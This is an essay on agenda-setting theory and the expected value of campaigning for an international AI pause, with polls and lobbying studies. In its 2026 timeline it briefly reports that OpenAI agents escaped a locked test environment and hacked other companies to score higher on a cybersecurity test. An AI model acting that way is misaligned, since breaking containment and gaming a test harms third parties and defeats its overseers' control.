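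A proposal survives among specialists if it looks technically workable, fits their values and has a tolerable cost. Kingdon thought specialists also ask whether the public would put up with it and whether elected politicians might be receptive. Research on verification has made an AI pause look more workable than it did in 2023, but its cost has probably risen. About 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so even specialists who like the idea of a pause have to explain what would happen to people's pensions.

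The politics stream includes elections, the national mood, pressure from interest groups and changes of government. These determine whether politicians have a motive and an opportunity to act.

Kingdon says that a policy window is open when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and politicians want to adopt it. These windows rarely stay open for long, and most close before anyone has used them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that specialists may need to prepare a solution before anyone asks for it, because attention often moves on before they can design one.

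Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who invest time, money and reputation in a proposal and try to connect it to a problem when a window opens. He thought their power was limited, and compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave". MIRI's researchers are doing something similar by drafting a treaty that no government has requested.

The economist Milton Friedman wrote in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Advocates of ambitious policies often quote this as a reason to keep an unpopular idea in circulation. But many ideas are available at any time, including the use of powers that governments already have, and Friedman's remark gives no reason to expect officials to choose the one its advocates prefer.

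### Quick changes and slow ones

Not every new policy takes years to develop. In 1984, the political scientist Nelson Polsby distinguished acute innovations from incubated ones. In an acute innovation, people close to the responsible agencies come up with the idea, consider few alternatives and mostly agree, and the government acts quickly. His examples include the Truman Doctrine and civilian control of atomic energy. In an incubated innovation, such as Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, people further from power develop the idea, and years of research and argument follow.

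Polsby's categories are looser than they look. John F. Kennedy's government set up the Peace Corps soon after he mentioned the idea in a campaign speech, but Polsby counted it as incubated because people had long discussed national service and voluntary youth groups. The Kirkus reviewer objected that these earlier ideas seemed irrelevant. Almost any policy has some precursor, so a historian who looks back far enough can make nearly every innovation appear incubated.

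Still, the distinction helps show who writes the policy. Galston and McElvein, in *Institutional innovation*, apply it to American government agencies. Politicians created the Department of Homeland Security quickly after a catastrophe, and people near the centre of government worked out the alternatives as they went along. The Environmental Protection Agency took much longer and began further from the centre. Galston and McElvein also find that slow campaigns tend to become partisan as they gain publicity. The pause has mostly followed the slow route, since people outside government have spent years developing it. If an emergency led a government to act within days, its own officials would probably decide what to do, and they might not read the campaigners' drafts.

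*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, explains why policy can stay still for decades and then change abruptly. They traced the treatment of nuclear power, pesticides, tobacco and other subjects over many years, and found that a small group often controls both how people understand an issue and who gets to decide it, which they call a policy monopoly. For example, officials and companies who saw nuclear power as a source of cheap energy long controlled American nuclear policy. They lost control after opponents made safety the issue and took it to courts, state governments and other congressional committees.

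*Explaining Punctuations* (2013) attributes such jumps to two kinds of friction. People and institutions can attend to only a few things at a time, so they neglect most problems until one seems urgent and then overreact to it. Institutional rules and procedures also hold change back. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) measured decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found that friction increased at the later stages of policymaking in all three countries. A senator can hold a hearing on AI within weeks, but a statute needs majorities in both chambers and usually a president's signature. Advocates should therefore expect a proposal to get attention long before it becomes law, if it ever does.

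Kingdon thinks a radical proposal must first become acceptable to specialists, which usually means making it more like existing policy. Baumgartner and Jones think a campaigner can sometimes skip this step by finding a committee, court or agency that isn't committed to current practice. Cairney and Jones regard the two accounts as compatible, since each fits some cases.

### How well the theories predict

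Researchers have applied Kingdon's framework hundreds of times, but reviewers have been unimpressed. Cairney and Jones examined 41 studies that an expert on the framework had picked as good examples. Only a few connected their case to wider theory in a sophisticated way, and some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's own concepts. An earlier review of 311 studies found that most used the framework superficially. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 more from 2014 to 2022 and repeated the criticism that researchers often fail to define or measure the key terms consistently. They are now trying to agree on shared hypotheses.

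A historian who knows that a law passed can nearly always find a window that opened beforehand. But if the only proof of an open window is that a law passed, the framework can't forecast windows, so it can't help an advocate decide whether to spend next year's budget now.

Cairney and Zahariadis proposed conditions for a proposal's success that researchers can measure. Signé reports that the political conditions are a governing party that "owns" the issue, a favourable national mood and weak organised opposition. An American pause would meet one of these at most. The mood is fairly favourable, but the companies that stand to lose money are among the richest in the world. Neither party clearly owns the issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll (Labow, 2026), found that 39 per cent of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI, and that those who chose one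 party split almost evenly between the two.

Kingdon's original framework also explains only how an issue gets onto the agenda. Signé describes later versions that add a second window for the decision, when party numbers and vetoes matter more. An international pause would need both windows to open in at least two capitals at about the same time, and they may open for different reasons in each. Van den Dool and Qiu (2025) reviewed 178 articles that applied the framework to China and found that the politics stream dominates there and the national mood plays only a limited role. A campaign that changed American public opinion would therefore do little by itself to open a window in Beijing.

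### The pause from 2023 to 2026

The idea of a pause began with far more public support than most fringe proposals get. Less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About 69 per cent were in favour and 13 per cent against. The question mentioned the fears of more than 1,000 technology leaders and gave no opposing argument, which probably raised support.

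Support has not grown since. In the summer of 2025, 67 per cent supported a pause on systems that can outperform people at most tasks and 16 per cent opposed it, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). Polls about the speed of AI have also been flat. In August 2023, 72 per cent of voters preferred slowing AI development, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). In May 2026, 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, as Tech Newsday reported in *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Labow gives 64 per cent for late September, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans agreeing. The pollsters asked different questions, so small differences between these numbers mean little, but there is no sign of a large increase.

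CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Voters also care much more about other issues. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Holly Elmore, who organises the campaign group PauseAI US, recalls that AI safety experts in Berkeley dismissed the early polls because the public did not consider the issue important. She replies that, three years later, Americans rank AI danger above abortion or guns. A July 2026 voter poll for the news site Puck (2026) narrowly supports her. AI was one of the two most important issues for 4 per cent of voters, compared with 2 per cent each for abortion and gun rights and 45 per cent for the cost of living. Some of that 4 per cent may have been thinking about jobs rather than danger. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026), which let people name the most important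 issue in their own words, AI did not make the list of answers, although climate did with 1 per cent. In a poll for the magazine The Argument, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter thought humanity could go extinct yet did not rank AI as important.

The large change came among politicians and company leaders, and most of it took place within six months of 2026:

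- On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this jolted the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry.
- On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide. It disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its code.
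- In the second week of June, Mitt Romney, a former Republican senator and presidential candidate, called the risk of extinction from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority", according to Elmore.
- On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.
- On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies in order to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, and he later said that the industry might have to "pace" development.
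- On 12 September, Amodei published his call for a slowdown. As Cheng (2026) describes it in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, he wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, then shared standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt to include authoritarian governments.

Over the same summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording. The bills by Sobel and by Sanders and Casar followed in September.

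The day after the export controls took effect, Elmore called them "a partial pause in one swoop". They showed that the American government could take a leading company's best models out of use almost overnight, which many people had thought unrealistic. But the government restricted who could use two finished models without ordering Anthropic to stop training new ones, which a real pause would require. The restrictions were also brief. The government let the models return on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

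The episode fits Friedman's remark, since officials who decided to act used a legal power they already had rather than any of the drafts advocates had written. It also fits Baumgartner and Jones's account, because the decision came from a department that controls exports, a very different venue from the committees that had been debating AI safety laws.

In the autumn of 2026, the pause still had only a weak claim to a place on the agenda. Legislators had introduced bills that included or resembled one, but no government supported them. The Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposed slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage. Pacing had advanced furthest, and some of its leading supporters, including Amodei, still opposed a pause.

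### Why attention changed

Elmore compares the change to the acceptance of gay marriage, which almost none of the older adults around her supported in 2000. She argues that people judge their opinions against those of the people around them, so once a view becomes normal, they forget that they ever resisted it. They also assume that today's limits on respectable opinion are permanent. If she is right, forecasters will tend to underestimate the chances of radical proposals.

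Her argument explains why people fail to notice such changes, but it doesn't show that campaigners caused this one. The dates are better evidence of their influence. In January 2026, Lord Hunt asked British ministers about a moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its help. Sanders introduced his bill to halt data centres in March. Both acted before Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. ControlAI also wrote the draft behind Sobel's bill. Campaigners plainly gave some politicians both the idea and the wording.

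Advocacy explains less about why company leaders acted when they did. Campaigners had been asking for a pause for three years, with roughly constant public support, before the first frontier company proposed a way to coordinate one. A supporter of Kingdon could answer that softening up works slowly and shows no results until a policy window opens. That may be true, but they could say the same after a delay of any length, so the timing isn't strong evidence that advocacy caused the change.

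Rising capabilities fit the timing better. In one announcement, Anthropic called for a pause mechanism and warned that AI might soon build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Amodei has said he changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research. The effect seems to have been strongest on people who work with the models. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people had fallen by only seven points since 2023, with even smaller changes for other tasks. Public worry about employment rose more. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent a year earlier.

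Worry about jobs may influence Congress more than fear of extinction does. Signé cites Schiff's 2024 finding that public discussion of AI on social media affected what Congress paid attention to when it was about economics, but not when it was about ethics. Schiff's data predate the events of 2026, and extinction fits neither category neatly. Even so, the finding suggests that a member of Congress who hears from worried voters may respond with a bill about jobs.

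Rising capabilities can't be the whole explanation either. They rose quickly in 2024 and 2025 without any comparable change among company leaders, and more capable models give each government a stronger reason to get one before its rivals do. Trump and Amodei saw much the same progress but reached different conclusions about speed.

The July hacking incident can't have started the change, because Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism, Romney's statement and the export controls all came first, although many accounts of 2026 give the incident a central place. It clearly affected Altman, who called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and it probably won over people at OpenAI whom warnings alone had not persuaded. Birkland's conditions help to explain this effect, since the cause was clear, the victims were identifiable companies, and organised groups were already asking for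 a slowdown. Judging by the polls from May and September, the incident affected the general public much less.

The remaining explanation is that people inside the companies changed their minds and brought everyone else with them. Their support mattered because opponents could no longer say that only outsiders who did not understand the technology wanted to slow it down. But they changed their minds mainly because of what their models could do and had already done, so this explanation depends on the others. The companies also changed the proposal. Campaigners had asked for a halt, while the petition and Amodei's essay called for a slower pace, which would leave the companies in business. Signé reports that some researchers now call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can define the problem, offer the solution and pay for the lobbying.

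The most plausible account is that rising capabilities determined the timing and the companies largely determined which version of restraint gained ground. Campaigners had kept stronger versions available, and the July incident widened support for a slowdown that others had already proposed. Nobody can properly test this account with a single case in which all of these things happened together. The events of 2026 are therefore far from enough to conclude that persistence works or that only accidents do.

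### A proposal that went nowhere

Theories of agenda-setting also suffer from selection bias. Polsby examined innovations that became policy, and Galston and McElvein studied agencies that exist. Such cases can show that some ideas succeed after a long incubation, but not how many others fail after an equally long one.

The proposal for a world government never succeeded. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists argued that only a world federation could prevent nuclear war. In 1946, just over half of Americans told pollsters that they wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government that controlled every country's armed forces. Campaigners founded the United World Federalists the following year, and a committee at the University of Chicago published a draft world constitution in 1948.

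By 1949, the campaign also had supporters in Congress. More than 100 House members, including the future presidents John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution to make world federation a fundamental objective of American foreign policy. Committees held hearings, but Congress never passed the resolution. After the Korean War began in June 1950, hardly anyone in Washington still thought that the United States could share a government with the Soviet Union. Some state legislatures withdrew their endorsements, and the movement shrank. A few organisations still campaign for world federation.

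In Kingdon's terms, the federalists had a frightening problem and a finished text, and for a few years the national mood was on their side. But they had no prospect of agreement with the Soviet Union, and campaigning in America could not change that. Advocates of an AI pause face a similar difficulty with China. They are asking for much less, since a pause would leave every government in place, and the United States and the Soviet Union did agree to a partial nuclear test ban in 1963. Still, polls, famous supporters and congressional sponsors made world federation look far more likely in 1949 than it was.

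## What a campaign that will probably fail is worth

A fair judgment of a campaign depends on what its organisers could reasonably expect when they started. The world federalists lost, but they may still have been right to campaign, just as a householder can be right to buy fire insurance in a year without a fire. The usual method is to calculate what economists call the expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products.

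For a campaign that promotes a single proposal, the calculation is:

Net value = Δp × V + Σ(Δq × W) − C

V is how much better the world would be if governments adopted the proposal, and Δp is how much the campaign changes the chance of adoption. W and Δq are the same two quantities for another proposal that the campaign affects, and Σ is the sum of W × Δq over all such proposals. C is the money, attention and credibility that the campaign uses up. V, W and C can be in any units, as long as they share them.

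The formula does not include the chance of adoption itself. If two campaigns cost the same, one that raises the chance of a pause from 1 to 2 per cent is worth as much as one that raises it from 50 to 51 per cent. A critic who opposes campaigning because a pause will never happen therefore also has to argue that campaigning won't raise the chance enough to cover the costs.

V can also be negative. Someone who thinks a pause would do more harm than good should count every increase in its chances as a loss.

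### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a pause is worth 100 units and a testing law with power to block release is worth 10. A campaign for the pause raises its chance by 0.1 percentage points, a gain of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 units. The campaign also annoys a few legislators who might have voted for the testing law, which lowers that law's chance by one percentage point, a loss of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 units. The two effects cancel, so the campaign is a net loss once its organisers have paid for it.

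If a pause is ten times better than the testing law, the campaign has to add at least one percentage point to the pause's chance of being adopted for every ten points it takes from the testing law's. The campaign could therefore be a mistake even if its organisers are right about how much better a pause is.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone. Results are in units, before costs.

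| Input | Starting value | Lower value | Result | Higher value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, value of the pause | 100 | 50 | −0.05 | 200 | +0.10 |
| W, value of the testing law | 10 | 5 | +0.05 | 20 | −0.10 |
| Δp, change in the pause's chance | +0.1 points | +0.01 points | −0.09 | +1 point | +0.90 |
| Δq, change in the testing law's chance | −1 point | −2 points | −0.10 | +1 point | +0.20 |

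The ranges are also guesses, but they reflect how little anyone knows about each input. People who agree about the dangers of AI might disagree about V by a factor of two. For Δp, a factor of ten in either direction is reasonable, and it changes the result far more than anything else in the table. Δq matters most for its sign. If the campaign makes the testing law look reasonable by comparison, the same one-point effect doubles the campaign's value instead of wiping it out. Public argument about a pause is mostly about V, which matters less in this example than Δp or Δq.

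Organisers can estimate C by asking what else they could have done with the same staff and money. If they could have raised the testing law's chance by half a point, C is at least 0.05 units, or half of what they gain by campaigning for the pause. Lost credibility is harder to count. It makes a group less persuasive about its other proposals, but Δq may already include that damage, in which case adding it to C would count it twice.

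### How much lobbying changes

The best evidence on how often campaigns succeed comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), a study of lobbying in Washington. To avoid looking only at famous fights, as such research usually does, the researchers drew lobbying organisations at random from official disclosure reports, giving more weight to the busiest, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, grouped participants who wanted the same outcome into 214 "sides", and followed every issue for four years.

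Policy had not changed at all on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 of them after four. But 27 of the 40 changes were significant and only 13 were modest. Congress often makes a large change when it does act, which is somewhat encouraging for people who ask for one. The significant changes included a prescription drug benefit for older Americans and permanent normal trade relations with China, though presidents supported both.

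Money was a surprisingly poor predictor of who won. The side with more resources won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on which resource the researchers measured. According to a synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. These figures don't show that lobbying does nothing, because large imbalances were rare. Heavy spending by one side tends to bring out heavy spending by the other, and rich groups often share a side with poor ones. People seeking change got some on five of the 12 issues where they had a large advantage in resources, while policy changed on one of the seven where their opponents had that advantage.

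Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated that when a side that wants change moves from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to its opponents, its chance of some success within two years rises from 17 to 32 per cent. They found no significant effect over four years. We can't simply use the 15-point difference as Δp, because organisations put money into fights they expect to win, so some of it probably reflects their forecasts rather than the effect of their spending.

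The president's position mattered more than money. When the administration defended existing policy, the chance of change within two years was 6 per cent, compared with 24 per cent otherwise. The administration did so on 18 issues, and significant change came on one within two years and on three within four. A pause belongs in this group while Trump opposes slowing AI down, and it would be a bigger change than most of those lobbyists sought. Persuading the White House just to stay neutral might achieve more than doubling the campaign's budget.

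Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, comes closer to measuring Δp directly. She collected 538 energy policies from bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008, then used a game-theoretic model to estimate how much companies' spending changed each policy's chance of becoming law. The average change was 0.05 percentage points. A coalition that faced no rival lobbying would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance by 1.2 percentage points.

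These effects are tiny, yet Kang puts the average return on lobbying at between 137 and 152 per cent. The return is high because, as in our formula, the effect is multiplied by the value of the policy, which averaged more than $500 million to the group that lobbied on it. 1.2 per cent of $500 million is $6 million, twice the outlay. Lobbying was therefore a sensible bet for the companies, even though they had almost no influence on any one result.

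Her data also show how easily an observer can overlook a success. Only five of the 445 bills became law, about 1 per cent, but 8.4 per cent of the policies did, because the bills that passed contained more policies on average than those that failed. Legislators also move policies from one bill to another. For instance, a tax credit for solar energy failed as part of an energy bill and then became law in the 2008 bank bailout, so anyone who judged the solar lobby by the energy bill alone would have missed its success.

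Large organised opponents can have a much bigger effect on a close contest. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions but failed in the Senate in 2010. They estimated that lobbying reduced its chance of passing from 55 per cent to 42 per cent, according to EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago. Companies that expected to lose from the bill spent less than those that expected to gain, but their lobbying had more effect. emLab, Meng's research group in California, puts the expected social cost of that 13-point drop at $60 billion, which implies that the bill was worth about $460 billion.

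That is bad news for a pause, since wealthy AI companies would have the most to lose. It also suggests why Kang's average is so low. Most of the policies she studied were obscure and never came near a vote, whereas Waxman–Markey had passed the House and its outcome was uncertain.

None of these studies measures influence over which policies legislators consider in the first place. Kang (2015) notes that lobbyists may keep some policies off the agenda merely by being in Washington. If an AI company does this, there is no vote or bill for a researcher to count. It is equally hard to tell when campaigners are responsible for putting an idea on the agenda.

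The economist Gordon Tullock gave his name to the puzzle of why companies spend so little on lobbying if it works. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness* gives the example of the American car industry, which spent $70 million on lobbying in 2019, about 0.01 per cent of the value of the market for new vehicles. Lobbying may be a bargain that hardly anyone has noticed, or companies may know from experience how little it achieves. Kang's numbers fit somewhere between these explanations, because the companies she studied made good returns by having very small effects on very valuable policies.

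### Why nobody can grade a single campaign

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that funders usually can't tell how much a campaign achieved, even afterwards. They compared two American campaigns that ended in 2010, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Supporters of both had worked for more than a decade, spent heavily, built broad coalitions and prepared detailed plans. Congress passed the health bill, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck.

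Past success is a poor guide to future success because opponents learn. Flooding Congress with telephone calls worked until everyone did it. Teles and Schmitt also put little trust in interim goals, such as a target number of co-sponsors, because a campaign can meet all of them and still lose, or make no visible progress for years before it wins. They advise funders to spread their money across many organisations and judge them over long periods by how well they adapt.

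They also point out that a failed campaign can still produce gains. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US Constitution, fell short, but the courts later established much of what its supporters wanted. Such gains belong in the Σ term, and they may be the larger part of what an unlikely proposal achieves. But if campaigners can credit any later improvement to the campaign, no one can ever show that they wasted the money. Before the campaign starts, a sceptical donor should ask which other proposals it is supposed to help.

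### Estimates for pause campaigns

Supporters and critics of pause advocacy often focus on different terms of the formula. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a discussion opened by Eevee (2024), Marcus Abramovitch argued that a pause was "incredibly unlikely" and that other rules, such as chip registries and compulsory safety tests, would slow AI down while bringing further benefits. The first point concerns the level of p, so it doesn't by itself count against a campaign. The second is stronger, because it compares V with W and raises the question of what else advocates could do with their time. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, written by people who were raising funds for PauseAI, argues that the group is among the best uses of money for reducing AI risk. Its main reason is a claim about Δq, that a public movement would help other governance efforts succeed.

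Some people have tried to estimate Δp. A commenter on *One Year of PauseAI UK* multiplied three rough guesses, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and got a 0.5 per cent chance for one route by which British protests might succeed. The commenter added that this ignored two possibilities, that a protest of that size might have happened without the group and that Britain might not have enough influence to bring about a treaty. If we guess a 50 per cent chance that the protest needed the group and a 10 per cent chance that Britain has enough influence, the group's contribution to a treaty falls to 0.025 per cent, or 1 in 4,000. Like any product of guesses about related events, this figure could easily be too low by a factor of ten.

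The most explicit published reasoning is in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, by Michael Dickens, a donor who favours a pause. Dickens (2024) modelled donations to AI policy in general, without separating out a pause, and compared them with donations to technical alignment research. He discloses that he chose policy first and built the model afterwards. On what he calls his "made-up numbers", policy was about three times as cost-effective. The ratio rises above 1,000 with somewhat more pessimistic inputs, and falls below one if there is close to an even chance that researchers solve alignment without government intervention. This range is more informative than the threefold estimate, because it shows that a reader can get almost any answer by changing the assumed difficulty of alignment.

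Dickens's model does explain well why a long shot can still be worth backing. He compares a donation to a vote, which matters only if the result would otherwise have been a tie. He guesses that solving alignment would cost about $100 billion and that people will spend about $1 billion. If both guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten (a standard deviation of one power of ten each), the chance that spending will be enough is about 8 per cent. The chance that $1 billion would be enough falls below 1 in 10²² if we treat the cost as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10 billion, but nobody is that confident about the cost. Similarly, if we are very unsure how much pressure it would take to get a treaty, extra pressure has a better chance of being decisive than our central estimate suggests.

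In *Writing Your Representatives*, Dickens also estimated the cost of changing a vote by writing to legislators, starting from two randomised experiments. Volunteers in New Hampshire sent state legislators an average of three emails each in favour of a bill, and support among those legislators rose by 20 percentage points. In Michigan, an average of 22 telephone calls raised support by 12 points. Dickens reduced these effects to be cautious and scaled them up to the national population. His median estimate was that changing one outcome in the US Congress would take 2.2 million messages, or $58 million of people's time, with a 90 per cent range of $4 million to $500 million. A campaign of 19,000 messages would have about a 1 per cent chance of success.

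There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over to a pause. Each experiment covered one bill in one state legislature, where members get little mail. The model also assumes that a bill comes to a vote and that the vote could be close, but no pause bill had come to a vote by December 2026. *Writing Your Representatives* itself mentions four later field experiments in which professional lobbyists had no significant effect on legislators' positions. However, those lobbyists met the legislators only once or twice, and lobbyists say their influence depends on long relationships.

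Dickens's own donation plans show how the formula can favour a campaign that its supporter expects to fail. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he agreed with critics that the plan to pause AI would probably not work. "It's a bad plan," he wrote, but he thought every alternative was worse. He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, partly because it organises letters to Congress. If money bought messages at his median rate, $40,000 would give roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of changing one ordinary vote.

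By September 2026 he had become more pessimistic about what a successful campaign would achieve. His newsletter, Philosophical Multicore, lists a post from that month arguing that people would probably end a pause too early, with fatal results. This argument lowers V but doesn't change Δp. In August, though, he had written that he still wanted a pause.

### Hits and the campaigns nobody remembers

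Some philanthropists fund projects expecting most of them to fail. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, explained why Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, was willing to support work with a more than 90 per cent chance of failure. A grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. A few successes can make up for all the failures if they are large enough, as they do for investors in start-up companies.

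Karnofsky's examples are impressive. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving more than a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a single donor, funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when governments and other donors would not. Conservative foundations spent decades funding a legal movement that changed American law, though they had no way of knowing whether it would succeed.

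The argument is sound as arithmetic, but the evidence that hits are common enough is weak. If each campaign costs one unit and a hit is worth 50, a donor who backs 100 campaigns needs at least two hits to break even. We can't work out from a list of famous hits whether the true rate is five in a hundred or one in a thousand, because historians write about successes like the pill and forget the projects that failed. The world federalists are unusual in having left a record. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to count the successes among Open Philanthropy's own grants and offered $1,500 for carrying it out. Such a count would be much better evidence than the anecdotes if it also recorded grants that did harm.

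A pause also fits the hits model less well than crop research does because the outcomes of campaigns for it are closely linked. Investors back many companies whose fortunes are partly independent, so they can be fairly confident that one will succeed. Ten groups campaigning for an international pause all depend on the same decisions in Washington and Beijing, and if China refuses, all ten fail. This doesn't change the expected value of each campaign, but a donor who funds all ten has made something closer to one large bet and can't count on one success to make up for the others.

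### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Supporters of a pause often say that human extinction is at stake. If V includes everyone who might ever live, it could be so large that even a tiny Δp would outweigh any ordinary good. Many people feel that this reasoning goes wrong somewhere. Philosophers call the willingness to follow expected value however small the probability "fanaticism", and they disagree about whether it is a mistake.

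Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), show why it is hard to avoid. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each trade seems good because it multiplies the reward by ten and makes success only slightly less likely. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

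We can respond in one of these ways:

- accept every trade, and so give up a sure good for an almost hopeless gamble, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness;
- refuse at some step, and so turn down an enormously larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk, which they call timidity;
- say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first, which means giving up the principle that "better than" is transitive.

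All of them are unattractive, and Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must accept at least one.

Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless answer. He doesn't deny that fanaticism looks absurd, but in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) he argues that rejecting it is more absurd. People who reject it have to give up transitivity or deny that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slightly lower probability. Some of them must also make choices that they know they would reject if they learned more, whatever they learned, which is a strange thing for a rational person to do.

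In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues instead that we should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however large the prize. Otherwise, a stranger could take all our money by promising an astronomical reward tomorrow, since we could never be certain that the stranger was lying. Expected value may be a good guide over a long series of bets, but each of us has only one life, and a person who keeps paying for chances of one in a quadrillion will almost certainly lose money over that lifetime.

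Monton's rule is difficult to apply because it is unclear where to set the threshold and which probabilities to compare with it. We can divide any event into finer possibilities until each falls below the threshold, such as a pause signed on a Monday, or a pause signed on a Monday in Geneva. We can also divide an action among many people. If 19,000 people each decide that one letter has too small a chance to matter, none of them writes, and they lose the 1 per cent chance they had together.

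### Whether the chances are that small

People have proposed very different thresholds for ignoring unlikely outcomes. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. The mathematician Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, and Monton puts his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁵).

An organised campaign for a pause probably clears all of these thresholds. The 0.1 points in the worked example are a chance of 1 in 1,000, and even the discounted figure for PauseAI UK was 1 in 4,000. But if 19,000 letters have a 1 per cent chance of changing a vote in Congress, a single letter has a chance of about 1 in 1.9 million, which both Buffon and Condorcet would ignore. That is still about a billion times Monton's threshold, so he would have no reason to disregard a letter about a pause even if it were a thousand times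 less effective than Dickens's model implies.

Advocates usually don't have to settle the dispute between Wilkinson and Monton. Someone who refuses to buy lottery tickets can consistently support a campaign with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a difference, just as they can wear a seat belt.

The dispute becomes relevant when an advocate falls back on much smaller numbers and argues that even a one-in-a-trillion effect would make a campaign worthwhile because the whole future is at stake. But nobody can estimate an effect that small, or even tell whether it is positive. The campaign might just as well make a pause one trillionth less likely by alienating a senator. Even a committed fanatic needs some reason to think the gain is more probable than the loss, and there is no such reason at that scale.

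Enormous stakes also help less in choosing between AI proposals than campaigners tend to assume. Suppose that a pause would cut the chance of extinction by five percentage points and a testing law would cut it by half a point. The pause is then ten times as valuable whether the future holds ten billion people or ten trillion, because the value of each proposal grows in proportion to the number of people. A larger future is a reason to spend money on AI policy instead of a new concert hall, but it doesn't change how the two proposals compare. In the worked example, adding 0.1 points to the pause's chance of adoption is still worth as much as adding one point to the testing law's.

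## What happens when only part of a proposal is adopted

The calculation so far covers only two outcomes: the whole proposal passes, or nothing does. Legislatures usually pass something in between, such as a shorter pause or one that covers fewer companies, so V needs a separate value for each version that might pass.

Suppose again that a worldwide pause is worth 100 units. A campaign raises the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points and the chance that the United States pauses alone by one percentage point. If a one-country pause is worth 20 units, the campaign gains 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 units before costs. If it is worth −10 units, because someone less careful takes the lead, the two effects cancel. Partial versions are usually more likely than the full one, so misjudging their value can matter more than misjudging the value of the full version.

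Economists have known since the 1950s that adopting half of a policy doesn't always bring half the benefit. Yet many people assume that half a pause is worth roughly half as much as a whole one.

### The theorem of the second best

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a proof that when the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, the best remaining option generally violates some of the others too. A government that meets the other conditions one at a time can leave people worse off than if it had done nothing.

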